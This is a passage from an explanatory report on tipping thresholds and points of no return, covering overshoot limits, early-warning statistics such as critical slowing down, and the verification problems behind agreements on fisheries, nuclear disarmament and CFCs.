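The time left may also be longer than it looks, because a system can survive an overshoot of its tipping threshold. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how large the overshoot can be and how long it can last. If the pressure rises smoothly above the threshold and comes back down, the system avoids tipping as long as

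d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is the greatest distance by which the pressure exceeds the threshold, and t is the time it spends above it. The constant d depends on the system. It is the square of the rate at which the system recovers from a small disturbance when the pressure is just below the threshold, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold. Systems that recover slowly have a small d and can survive longer overshoots. Because the time is squared, an overshoot four times as large is safe for only half as long.

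The paper's example is a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land is warmer than the ocean, which draws in moist wind. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the wind. Haze from burning fuel and vegetation can weaken this cycle by reflecting sunlight. In the model, the region reflects 47 per cent of incoming sunlight today, and the monsoon shuts down if the share stays above about 53 per cent. An overshoot of half a percentage point is safe for about 30 years, and an overshoot of two percentage points is safe for about 15.

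Suppose the reflected share is rising by 0.2 percentage points a year when it crosses the threshold, and people then start reducing that rate by 0.02 points each year. Under the braking formula from the running example, the share peaks ten years later, one point above the threshold, and is back below it after twenty. With the paper's value of d, the left side of the inequality is about 13, so the monsoon survives even though people acted only at the crossing. If the share had been rising by 0.3 points a year, the same effort would have let it peak 2.25 points above the threshold and stay above it for thirty years. The left side would then be about 64, four times the limit. With a fixed braking effort, the left side grows with the fourth power of the speed at which the pressure crosses the threshold.

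Ritchie and colleagues offer the monsoon figures as an illustration and not as guidance for policy. The rule itself assumes that the overshoot is small. For large ones it is too generous, as Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, have shown. In the simplest case they solve, the pressure jumps above the threshold and later drops back to its old level. The longest safe time is then proportional to

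(1/√H) × arctan(1/√H)

where H is the size of the overshoot divided by the margin that separated the pressure from the threshold before the jump. When H is small, the arctangent hardly changes and the inverse-square relation holds. As H grows, the safe time falls further and further below it.

| Overshoot compared with the old margin | Safe time, as a share of what the inverse-square relation gives |
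|---|---|
| One hundredth | 94% |
| One tenth | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Ten times | 19% |

After a small overshoot, the system spends most of its time moving slowly past the midpoint between its old equilibrium and the point of no return, because the push is weakest there. A large overshoot drives the system straight across, and doubling the push then halves the crossing time.

Random disturbances reduce the safe time further. Ritchie and colleagues found that a disturbed system can tip even if the pressure never crosses the threshold, so here too the analyst has to choose an acceptable risk before giving a date.

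Some parts of the climate can stay past their thresholds much longer than others before changing irreversibly. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) used simple models in which warming peaks and then settles at 1.5 °C. According to Mongabay (2021), the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon could change irreversibly within decades of crossing their thresholds, but scientists believe the closest tipping points are in slower systems. Joe Clarke, one of the researchers, said this "may give us a lifeline".

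A planner who distrusts such estimates can require that the pressure never cross the threshold. *Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios* derives an upper limit on the path of carbon dioxide, which must stay below the model's threshold of about 478 parts per million throughout. A promise of eventual decline is not enough, because carbon dioxide can cross the threshold before it starts to fall. For a slow system, this condition is stricter than necessary and gives a deadline earlier than the true one.

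### A date from a very simple model

A precise date can come out of a model that deserves no trust. Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, gave humanity less than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse. They adapted a model of Easter Island to the whole world, with N for the number of people and R for the area of forest:

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/(βR))

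dR/dt = r′R × (1 − R/R_c) − a₀NR

The population grows as long as it is smaller than βR, the number of people the remaining forest can support. Forest regrows slowly towards its original area R_c, and people clear it at a rate that depends on the size of the population. Starting from the year 2000, the population rises to a peak, which Bologna and Aquino call the "no-return point", and then collapses.

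The date of the no-return point depends mainly on β, the number of people that each square kilometre of forest can support. They got one value, 170, by dividing an estimate of the most people the Earth can feed, 10 billion, by the forest area before civilisation, 60 million square kilometres. This puts the no-return point in 2022, 22 years after the model's start. Fitting the model to recent population growth gave a β between 700 and 900, and a value of 700 moves the point to 2130. They considered 170 the most realistic value.

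That value contradicts other figures in the same paper. With 40 million square kilometres of forest left, a β of 170 means that the Earth can support 6.8 billion people, and the model's population can never grow beyond that. But the paper gives the actual population as 7.5 billion, so the run that Bologna and Aquino preferred was already wrong when they published it.

The "no-return point" is the moment when the population peaks if people go on clearing forest as before. If they stopped clearing then, the forest and the population would both grow again in the equations, so it is not a point of no return in this report's sense either. Like the collapses that Frank and colleagues simulated, the collapse after this peak shows only that a single policy, continued clearing, fails.

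The model allows only a technological escape. A run counts as a success if humanity's energy use reaches the whole output of the Sun, about 40 trillion times today's use, before the population peaks. Even if energy use doubles every two years whenever the economy is growing, which Bologna and Aquino call rather optimistic, this takes about 180 years on average. The figure of less than 10 per cent is the chance of reaching that level in time when β is 700. We can infer very little from it about the chance that people will protect enough forest.

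A year later, Aquino and Bologna (2021), in *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability*, changed one assumption by letting the population's growth rate decline by 1.7 per cent a year, in line with the trend since 1960. With β at 700, the chance of avoiding collapse rose from between 10 and 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. With β below 600, it remained very low.

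The model that Aengenheyster and colleagues used has only seven variables, but they checked that it reproduced the temperatures that much larger models gave for several emission paths, so its small size is not the main problem. They also published a separate date for each policy and each level of risk, so readers who disagree with the assumptions behind 2035 can see how far the date would move.

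## Looking for warning signs when no model can be trusted

The date that Bologna and Aquino gave for the world's forests depended mostly on one number that they could not estimate precisely. For many other systems, nobody has equations that even roughly fit. Researchers have therefore looked for general warning signs that should appear in the record of almost any system as it approaches a threshold. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) treats fitting a model as sensible when a good one exists, and turns to these general signs for the many ecosystems that lack one.

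### A slower return

A marble in a steep bowl rolls back to the bottom soon after a nudge. As the bowl gradually flattens, the marble takes longer to return after each nudge, and once the bowl is flat it does not return at all. Many systems lose stability in this way as the pressure on them nears a tipping threshold, and scientists call the slower recovery *critical slowing down*. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea to physicists' studies of magnets near the temperature at which magnetism is lost.

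Let x be the distance between a system and its usual state. Recovery shrinks x at a rate λ, while random shocks of strength σ keep disturbing it:

dx/dt = −λx + random shocks of strength σ

After a single shock, x shrinks as e^(−λt), so it falls to about 37 per cent of its initial size in 1/λ years, known as the *return time*. Researchers can rarely disturb an ecosystem in a controlled way and time its recovery, but they can estimate λ from its everyday fluctuations.

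The first signal is the variance, the average squared distance from the usual state. Shocks add σ² to it every year. Recovery removes 2λ times the variance, because the square of a shrinking distance shrinks twice as fast as the distance itself. The two balance when

variance = σ² / (2λ)

The second signal is the *lag-one autocorrelation*, the correlation between each measurement and the next. If the measurements are Δt apart, a deviation of x leaves x × e^(−λΔt) on average by the next one, so the correlation is

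exp(−λΔt)

Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0.2 per year. The return time then grows from one year to five, and the variance from 0.5σ² to 2.5σ². The autocorrelation between successive yearly measurements rises from 0.37 to 0.82.

The fish in the invented bay would show the same signs if the villages caught a fixed tonnage each year and slowly raised it. Under the growth equation used earlier, the stock can sustain a catch of at most about 806 tonnes a year.

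| Steady yearly catch (tonnes) | Stock settles at (tonnes) | Return time (years) | Variance, compared with no fishing | Autocorrelation of yearly counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 413 | 11,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 667 | 10,000 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.83 |
| 788 | 9,000 | 16 | 8 | 0.94 |

Most of the rise in variance comes late. At a catch of 667 tonnes, the villages have used up more than four fifths of their room before the threshold, but the variance has not yet tripled. Another 121 tonnes triples it from that level, and by then the villages are within 18 tonnes of the threshold.

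### Finding the signal in a record

About 56 million years ago, roughly 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon entered the air and oceans in less than about 5,000 years, and the planet warmed by about 5 °C. Armstrong McKay and Lenton (2018), in *Reduced carbon cycle resilience across the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, asked whether the carbon cycle had been losing stability beforehand. They used chemical measurements of sediment from the South Atlantic seafloor, spaced roughly 3,000 years apart.

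They filled in points so that the measurements were evenly spaced, and subtracted a smoothed curve to remove long-term trends. Then they calculated the autocorrelation and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) inside a window half as long as the record, moving the window forward step by step. They used a statistic called Kendall's τ to measure how consistently each result rose. To estimate how often chance alone would produce such a rise, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 artificial records.

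Any of these steps can create a false signal or hide a real one. Filled-in points resemble their neighbours, which raises the autocorrelation. A curve that follows the data too closely removes the slow swings the researcher is looking for. A short window picks up recent changes but gives less reliable estimates. Armstrong McKay and Lenton therefore repeated the analysis without filled-in points and with windows from a quarter to three quarters of the record's length.

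They found consistent evidence that the carbon cycle had been losing stability for about 1.5 million years before the event. They said this fits a tipping point but cannot prove one, and they found no support for a tipping point in deep-ocean temperature. Even if the signal was a true warning, it lasted about 300 times as long as the carbon release that followed, so an observer at the time could have read it correctly and still had no idea when the release would begin.

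Most records are far too short for this kind of work. Suppose the villages have twenty yearly fish counts from before they began to fish and twenty from a period with a steady catch of 667 tonnes. The true autocorrelation has risen by 0.23, but the random error in the difference between the two estimates is about as large. The villages would need about 75 counts in each period for the rise to be twice the error. Counting more often would help only a little, because the precision depends mainly on how many times the stock could recover from a shock during each period. *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* reports the same difficulty with real data, which covered too few years before the collapse to test for rising variance.

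### Fast and slow remedies

A late signal may still be early enough if people have a remedy that works quickly. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock examined this in *Turning back from the brink* (2009), using a model of a lake fishery. The model grew out of a series of whole-lake experiments, according to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*. When large fish are plentiful, they keep the small fish in check by eating them. But small fish eat the young of large fish, so once large fish are scarce, few of their young survive and the lake can settle into a state dominated by small fish.

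Two human pressures can tip the model lake. Anglers catch the large fish, and people who build along the shore remove the fallen trees where young fish hide. Anglers can stop at once, but the hiding places return only gradually.

Biggs and colleagues found that people could wait to act until an ecosystem shift had begun if they could change the pressure rapidly, but had to start well before the shift if they could change it only gradually. The warning signals rose strongly only once the shift was under way, which was often too late. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), cutting the catch could still work ten years into the shift, but restoring the shoreline had to start at least 45 years before it. These deadlines were 55 years apart, so no single warning could serve for both actions.

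As a partial answer, Biggs and colleagues suggested acting when an indicator reaches a critical level instead of waiting for proof that it has risen. They proposed an indicator that compares slow fluctuations with fast ones, because slow fluctuations grow more as recovery weakens. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six indicators on a model of a lake polluted by nutrients, and a measure of this general type, based on the fast fluctuations, initially gave the best advance warning. But somebody has to choose the critical level, and if nobody has watched a similar system collapse, that choice requires a model, which the analyst lacked.

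### Turning back an algal bloom

Lakes are among the few ecosystems that researchers can deliberately push over a threshold. Carpenter (2011) gradually added top predators to one lake over three years to upset its food web, monitored the lake next to it for comparison, and saw warning signals. It was harder to tell whether anyone could act on such a signal in time.

A team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia tested this in 2015 and published the result as *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017). Cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, can form thick blooms when a lake receives too many nutrients. The team fertilised one lake until the warning signals crossed preset limits, then stopped. They left a second lake unfertilised and fertilised a third throughout.

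*Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) describes the first two lakes, which lie side by side in Michigan. Peter Lake, the experimental one, covers 2.7 hectares. From 1 June, the team added nitrogen and 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre each day, or only about 80 grams of phosphorus a day for the whole lake. Automatic sensors in both lakes took readings every five minutes. The team compared Peter Lake with its neighbour so that a hot week, which affects both lakes, would be less likely to set off the alarm. On 29 June, after four weeks, the signals crossed the limits and the team stopped adding fertiliser.

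Algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH in Peter Lake fell rapidly to levels similar to those in the unfertilised lake. The lake that kept receiving fertiliser had a large bloom.

This is good evidence that a warning can arrive in time to be useful, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers controlled the supply of extra nutrients and could stop it overnight. Most lakes have no matching lake nearby, and the soil around them may release phosphorus for years after farmers stop spreading it. Pace told the University of Virginia (2017) that early warnings could help people manage blooms if they can cut nutrients rapidly, but that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

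It is also unclear how close Peter Lake came to a lasting change. Batt and colleagues compare its bloom to models in which a steady state gives way to repeated swings, whereas their simulated lake can get stuck in a murky state. It enters that state when the phosphorus input rises above about 1 gram per square metre a year, and clears only when the input falls below about 0.52. A slight reduction just before the threshold would keep the lake clear, but restoring it afterwards means cutting the input by nearly half.

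Warnings were less consistent in other lakes. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* describes six trials in which researchers added nutrients. Five led to blooms, and at least one indicator signaled each bloom between 1 and 57 days ahead, though a one-day warning is of little use. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) reports that autocorrelation also rose in a lake that had no cyanobacterial bloom.

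The same statistic did not work every time either. Rising autocorrelation led the team to stop fertilising Peter Lake in 2015. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* describes a later experiment in which autocorrelation gave little or no warning and the standard deviation did much better. Watching several indicators makes it less likely that all of them miss a shift, but it also produces more false alarms. If four indicators each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34 per cent.

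These experiments are still the best evidence for the method. Gsell (2016) noted that researchers had found the signals in models, ancient climate records and experiments, but had hardly tested whether they generally work in records from natural waters.

### Missed alarms and false ones

Slowing down gives a warning only if the system approaches its threshold gradually. Suppose the bay holds 10,000 tonnes of fish and the villages take a steady 667 tonnes a year. If the stock falls below about 6,470 tonnes, it will keep shrinking as long as they take that much. A disease that kills 36 per cent of the fish in one season would reduce the stock below that level, and earlier counts would have shown no sign of the disease.

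A system can also tip because the pressure changes too fast. A forest might thrive in a climate three degrees warmer if its seeds had a thousand years to spread to suitable ground, but die out if the same warming took a century. No temperature along the way is deadly in itself, so there may be no threshold near which the forest would recover more slowly from disturbances.

Some systems even recover faster as they approach a shift. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite work by Titus and Watson on cases in which the safe region shrinks without flattening, like a bowl that becomes narrower while its sides stay steep. Variance and autocorrelation then fall as the danger grows. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call the usual signals necessary but not sufficient conditions for an approaching transition, but their own examples show that the signals can be necessary only when a system gradually approaches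 the ordinary kind of threshold.

False alarms also have ordinary causes. If the shocks become twice as strong, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers as fast as before. Autocorrelation doesn't change in that case, so it helps to check both. But both can also rise before a smooth, harmless change, as Kéfi and colleagues showed in work that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes discuss.

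A subtler mistake comes from choosing which records to study. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings named it the prosecutor's fallacy in 2012, after the courtroom error of confusing the chance of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the chance that he is innocent given the evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 identical fish stocks, none approaching a threshold, and 50 collapse through a run of bad years. A long decline looks much like slow recovery, so perhaps 30 of these 50 records show a warning signal. If the signal also appears by chance in 10 per cent of the other 950, another 95 stocks show it without collapsing.

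A researcher who collects only the records of collapsed stocks will report that 60 per cent of collapses gave a warning. But only 30 of the 125 stocks with a signal (24 per cent) collapsed, and even those 30 signals came from the bad luck itself rather than from any earlier loss of stability. This mistake is easy to make when working from archives, because people study famous collapses much more closely than systems to which nothing happened.

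### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. The northward flow also brings salt, which helps make the northern water dense enough to sink. If rain and melting ice dilute that water, less of it sinks, less salt arrives, and the circulation may weaken further by itself. This feedback is the main reason to suspect a tipping threshold.

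In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for slowing down in a long record of sea-surface temperatures, which they used as a stand-in for the strength of the circulation. They extended the trend to the point where recovery would fail, and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping time from historical data.

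A hypothetical ocean current shows how fragile such a date can be. Near the most common kind of threshold, λ² is proportional to the remaining distance, so if the pressure grows steadily, λ² falls linearly to zero. If λ was 0.5 per year at the start of a century, the time left at the end of the century depends on the value of λ at that point.

| λ at the end of the century | Years until the threshold |
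|---|---|
| 0.30 | 56 |
| 0.40 | 178 |
| 0.48 | About 1,200 |
| 0.50 | No approach detected |

An analyst who measures a λ of 0.4 from fifty years of data has a standard error of about 0.13, so her result is compatible with all four rows. The calculation also assumes that she knows the starting value exactly and that the pressure will keep growing at the same rate.

Changes in the measurements add to the trouble. Ships took the older sea temperatures, sparsely and by methods that changed over time. Suppose the true autocorrelation is 0.6 throughout. If random errors vary as much as the sea does, the measured value is only 0.3. If better instruments then cut the variance of the errors to a quarter of what it was, the measured value rises to 0.48, though the ocean has not changed. (The measured variance would fall at the same time, so an analyst who looks at both has a chance of noticing.)

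*Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) addresses another difficulty, deciding what to measure. In a system with many parts, slowing down happens mainly in one pattern of movement. A temperature that hardly takes part in that pattern may show no signal or even the opposite one. To find the right pattern, Lohmann and Gottwald use an algorithm that links similar states of the system and models a random walk among them. The patterns that fade most slowly during the walk correspond to the slowest ways the system recovers, and the analyst tracks the one that reflects recovery within the present state.

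The method gave strong warnings in simple models and in a detailed model of the world's oceans in which the Atlantic circulation tips. Lohmann and Gottwald also found that forecasting the time of tipping from growing fluctuations strictly requires such a quantity. This strengthens the objection to predicting tipping dates from whatever temperature record happens to be long enough. Their data sets typically contained about 10,000 points, but instruments have monitored the Atlantic circulation continuously only since 2004, which gives fewer than 300 monthly averages.

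The critics have the better case about the date, but that doesn't show that the circulation is safe. The weaknesses in the data that could create a false sign of lost stability could just as easily hide a real loss. A planner who wants a deadline would do better to choose a risk tolerance and use a range of ocean models than to extrapolate from the historical record.

### What the signal leaves out

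Slowing down measures how close a system is to losing its stability under the present pressure, but not what people could do next. When the disease reduces the bay's stock to 6,400 tonnes, the stock has tipped, meaning it will collapse if the villages go on taking 667 tonnes a year. But if they close the bay at once, the stock will be back at 8,000 tonnes in a little over two years, because the floor without fishing is still 2,000. The point of no return depends on that floor and on how quickly the villages can act, and they could not learn either of these from the fluctuations.

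The opposite mistake, taking healthy-looking fluctuations to mean there is still time to act, is more dangerous. Suppose the catch is 500 tonnes and rising by 100 a year, and the villages need four years to agree on a limit. The fluctuations look healthy today, but the catch will pass the 806-tonne threshold before anyone can stop it. Whether the fish survive then depends on how far the catch exceeds the threshold and for how long.

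In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra warn against treating the crossing of a threshold and the shift itself as one event. A system may tip long after it crosses the threshold, or not at all if it crosses back soon enough. They add that an abrupt change in a record generally doesn't reveal where the threshold was. Slow systems such as ice sheets are especially hard to assess, because a century of data covers too few of their recoveries from disturbances to give a clear signal.

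People can sometimes bring a system back even after it has started to shift. *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) simulates a polluted lake and the people who respond to the pollution, and describes the shift as a slippery slope that people can manage and even reverse. How long the lake takes to recover depends strongly on how late they adopt a policy and how slowly they carry it out. An alarm that goes off after the threshold has been crossed may therefore still be worth acting on.

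### Societies and institutions

Lohmann and Gottwald note that researchers have also looked for slowing down before financial crises and episodes of depression. There is only weak evidence that we could use the same statistics to tell when a government or an alliance is about to fail, and there are good reasons to expect the evidence to stay weak.

An institution would need a usual condition that it returns to after small shocks, and somebody would have to measure that condition the same way for a long time. Suppose an alliance takes about two years to recover from a typical quarrel, as the unfished bay does from a shock. By the same arithmetic, an analyst would need around 75 years of yearly measurements from each of two periods to detect a rise in autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.83. Few alliances have lasted 150 years, let alone under the same rules. Share prices are available by the second,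 but they may have little to do with whatever is losing stability.

Many political shifts are also more like the disease in the bay than the slow rise in the catch, since a coup or an invasion can overturn a stable arrangement within days. Historians choose their cases largely because they ended badly, so studies of past collapses are especially prone to the prosecutor's fallacy.

Catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change, became popular in the 1970s. Börner and Dijkstra recall that people applied it to economics, psychology and even linguistics, until critics objected that the applications lacked justification and predicted little. Börner and Dijkstra fear that loose talk of tipping points could end the same way.

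Analysts can still watch for slowing recovery without the statistics. To judge whether an inspection agency is losing its ability to recover, for example, they can look at how long it took to resume work after each budget cut or dispute. If the delays grew from two months to five and then eleven after interruptions of similar size, that is a reason to worry. Three cases are too few to rule out bad luck, but analysts can investigate what caused each delay, which an autocorrelation would not show.

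## Checking whether the parties can still reach and verify an agreement

The villages could lose the ability to agree on a closure without any change in fish counts. Suppose the bay still holds 9,000 tonnes of fish, which could recover as easily as before, but one village builds a walled harbour where outsiders cannot see what its boats bring in. The other villages will close the bay only if they can check that everyone has stopped fishing, and now they can't. They will not sign a closure unless the walled village lets outsiders in or somebody finds another way to count its catch.

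An analyst who assumes perfect coordination can overlook this danger. To estimate a deadline for real parties, the analyst also has to track how many of them must consent, whether they can detect violations, how much they have invested in the status quo, how fast they can communicate, and how fast the hazard develops.

### What makes agreement harder

If ten parties each have an independent 90 per cent chance of consenting, the chance of an agreement is 35 per cent when all ten must consent and 93 per cent when eight are enough. Real parties influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why the rule for consent can matter as much as the number of parties.

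Some arrangements make cheating easy to see. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which in the 1970s limited fishing licences, divided the water into numbered spots and assigned the spots by lot. Each fisher moved over one spot each day. The fishers needed no outside inspectors, since anyone who took the wrong spot was likely to meet its rightful user there.

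When detection is less reliable, the penalty has to be larger. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries signing environmental treaties should deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they cheat. If cheating gains a village 100 tonnes of fish and the other villages detect half of all cheating, the deposit must be worth more than 200 tonnes to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they detect only one case in ten, it must be worth more than 1,000 tonnes, which few villages could afford.

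Investment in the status quo tends to grow while people wait. Every new boat adds a loan to repay and a crew to compensate.

Communication has to be fast compared with the hazard. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, while a long-range missile could arrive in about half an hour. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. Parties negotiating over a hazard that takes decades to develop don't need one.

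### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that when a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

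Suppose an industry becomes strong enough in year 9 to block a ban, but the harm it does becomes clear only in year 12. People would then learn of the harm too late to ban the industry. They would have two years to act if research revealed the harm in year 7, or three if the industry were kept too small to block a ban until year 15.

Politics can also delay the necessary knowledge. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts a 1993 argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries and similar resources. Nobody knows exactly how much people can safely take, and those who profit push for the more optimistic estimates, so people can overuse the resource even where laws exist to restrain them.

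Collingridge's main advice was to choose technologies in which people can discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. He preferred many small units to a few large ones with long lead times and specialised infrastructure. In an invented example, a country can build either one power station for $5 billion over ten years or twenty small ones for $300 million each, finishing one every six months. The small stations cost $1 billion more in total. But if the design has a flaw that appears after two years of operation, the country finds it in year 12 with the large station, after spending the full $5 billion, and halfway through year 3 with the small ones, after spending $1.5 billion. On cost alone, the small stations are the better choice if the chance of such a flaw is above about 22 per cent.

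Planners may not notice that they are giving up this flexibility. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and the resulting demand seems to prove the planners right.

Parson accepts that the dilemma is real but thinks its starkest versions are wrong. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Engineers may not foresee everything a new engine will do, but they know what its exhaust contains and how to regulate it. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the risks are harder to calculate, but a small number of competent organisations can build in several layers of protection. Regulation usually comes late and then catches up, but Parson adds that this depends on nature not collapsing suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. His record of successes is therefore reassuring about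 pollution that clears when people stop emitting it, but much less so about damage that can pass a threshold and become irreversible.

For harder cases, Parson would impose controls earlier, under greater uncertainty, and let technical agencies tighten or loosen them as knowledge improves. Collingridge would have worried about those agencies. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought experts were often too optimistic and served the large organisations that employed them, and he wanted the affected groups to share power, each with a veto. Vetoes protect well against starting something dangerous, but they make it harder to stop something already under way. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, which would determine how many parties must consent.

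### Accounting for past production

Nuclear disarmament depends on controlling *fissile material*, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs require. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic work, from the mines onward, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first, and the plan failed.

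At that time only one country had atomic bombs, and it had very few. By 1955 three countries had them, and the two largest powers were producing material on an industrial scale. In March of that year, American delegates told a UN subcommittee that they doubted any plan could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons, because past production was difficult to account for. In May the Soviet Union acknowledged that states could evade international control and make bombs in secret. In July Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that the United States had not yet found an inspection method that would "make certain of the elimination of nuclear weapons" (*Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, 1955).

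Eisenhower proposed instead that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and allow each other to photograph them from the air. This would have given some protection against surprise attack, because an airfield is much easier to see than a few kilograms of plutonium in a shed. The Soviet Union rejected that too. Time reported that the United States later offered to put all future production under international supervision. A limit on future production does not require a complete account of past production, but it preserves whatever lead the larger producer has.

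Poor accounting was one reason for refusing an agreement, but probably not the main one. In *Statement by the President Reviewing the Government's Policies and Actions*, Eisenhower (1956) blamed the lack of an agreement entirely on the Soviet refusal to accept safeguards, but he also insisted that the United States had to keep its superiority in nuclear weapons. He warned that preparing a hydrogen bomb test could take up to two years, so a country that stopped preparing could lose its lead even if it detected a violation at once. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* concludes that neither side let diplomacy override its military position in the 1950s and 1960s, and that American support for ending production varied with the perceived balance of stockpiles.

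### Reading a reactor's past

In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) later showed that some of the lost production history could be recovered from physical evidence, and proposed checking a country's declared production against it. A reactor makes plutonium when uranium absorbs neutrons. Neutrons also strike the permanent parts of the reactor core, where they turn traces of other elements into long-lived radioactive isotopes. Inspectors can measure these isotopes in samples, estimate how many neutrons passed through each region, and from that calculate how much plutonium the reactor made. To check enriched uranium production, they can examine the depleted uranium that the enrichment plant left behind.

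Whether this is precise enough depends on how much plutonium a country has produced. Suppose a bomb takes 4 kilograms, and the other parties will accept uncertainty about ten bombs, or 40 kilograms. If inspectors can estimate total production to within a fraction e, the uncertainty stays within 40 kilograms until the country has produced 40/e kilograms. The last column shows when a country making 400 kilograms a year would pass that total.

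| Error in the estimate | Most production that inspectors can verify (kg) | Years until the country passes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 1 |
| 5% | 800 | 2 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 5 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 10 |

Better methods therefore reopen a window that had closed. But if the country has made 100 tonnes, an error of 1 per cent leaves a tonne in doubt, enough for 250 bombs. Errors in the method itself would not cancel out across many reactors, as independent errors partly do. Inspectors would also have to subtract the material used in tests or lost as waste, which adds more error.

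How much these 250 bombs matter depends on how many the agreement allows. If each side keeps 1,000, a rival with 250 more has a modest advantage, but if everyone is supposed to have none, 250 or even ten could be decisive.

South Africa was a much easier case. It had built six bombs from highly enriched uranium, and it dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After the government revealed the programme in 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined its facilities and operating records and found no sign that South Africa had kept any bombs or material. The programme was small, the records had largely survived, and the government wanted to convince outsiders that it had disarmed.

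Without that cooperation, inspectors may discover that a declaration is false but be unable to establish the truth. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), the IAEA found in 1992 that North Korea was hiding information about how much material it had produced. North Korea then refused access to two sites that might have helped to determine the amount. Inspectors may also not know that a site exists. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, partly close to the sites that the IAEA was inspecting. Nuclear archaeology cannot reveal undiscovered reactors, because it reconstructs the history of reactors that inspectors already know about.

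*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Fetter 1998) lists the usual reasons for thinking that nobody could verify a world without nuclear weapons. Governments could hide a few bombs, a few bombs would give a country great power over those that had none, and people would still know how to build more. Accounting for past production addresses only the first of these problems. Fetter (1997) was fairly hopeful because he thought existing arms treaties already provided the foundations for verification, and inspectors could add to them by tagging warheads and monitoring the gates of the plants that dismantle them. Some of those foundations have since been lost. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, and inspections under New START stopped in 2020.

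The admissions of 1955 still hold if an agreement requires certainty that no bombs remain in a country that has made many tonnes of nuclear material. They do not show that the world had passed a point of no return for deep reductions, or for complete disarmament by countries with small programmes. But the physical evidence can disappear when a country demolishes old reactors, mixes its waste or discards its records. Governments could preserve the reactors, unmixed waste and records now, before they agree on any reductions. This would keep a later agreement possible without weakening their military position much.

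### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many ozone molecules. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

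On Parson's account, this should have been one of the harder problems. CFCs were already in wide use when scientists identified a new way in which they did harm, and he associates that combination with delay and bitter argument. The treaty came thirteen years after the hypothesis, and governments signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons in 1955 | CFCs in 1987 |
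|---|---|---|
| Consent | Two rivals could each block an agreement | A few industrial countries made most of the gases |
| Detection | Inspectors could easily miss hidden bombs | Air samples could reveal large violations |
| Investment | Both sides relied on the weapons for defence | Firms could develop substitutes |
| Communication | Fast enough for talks, slow in a crisis | Fast enough |
| Hazard | A war could destroy cities within hours | Damage built up over decades |

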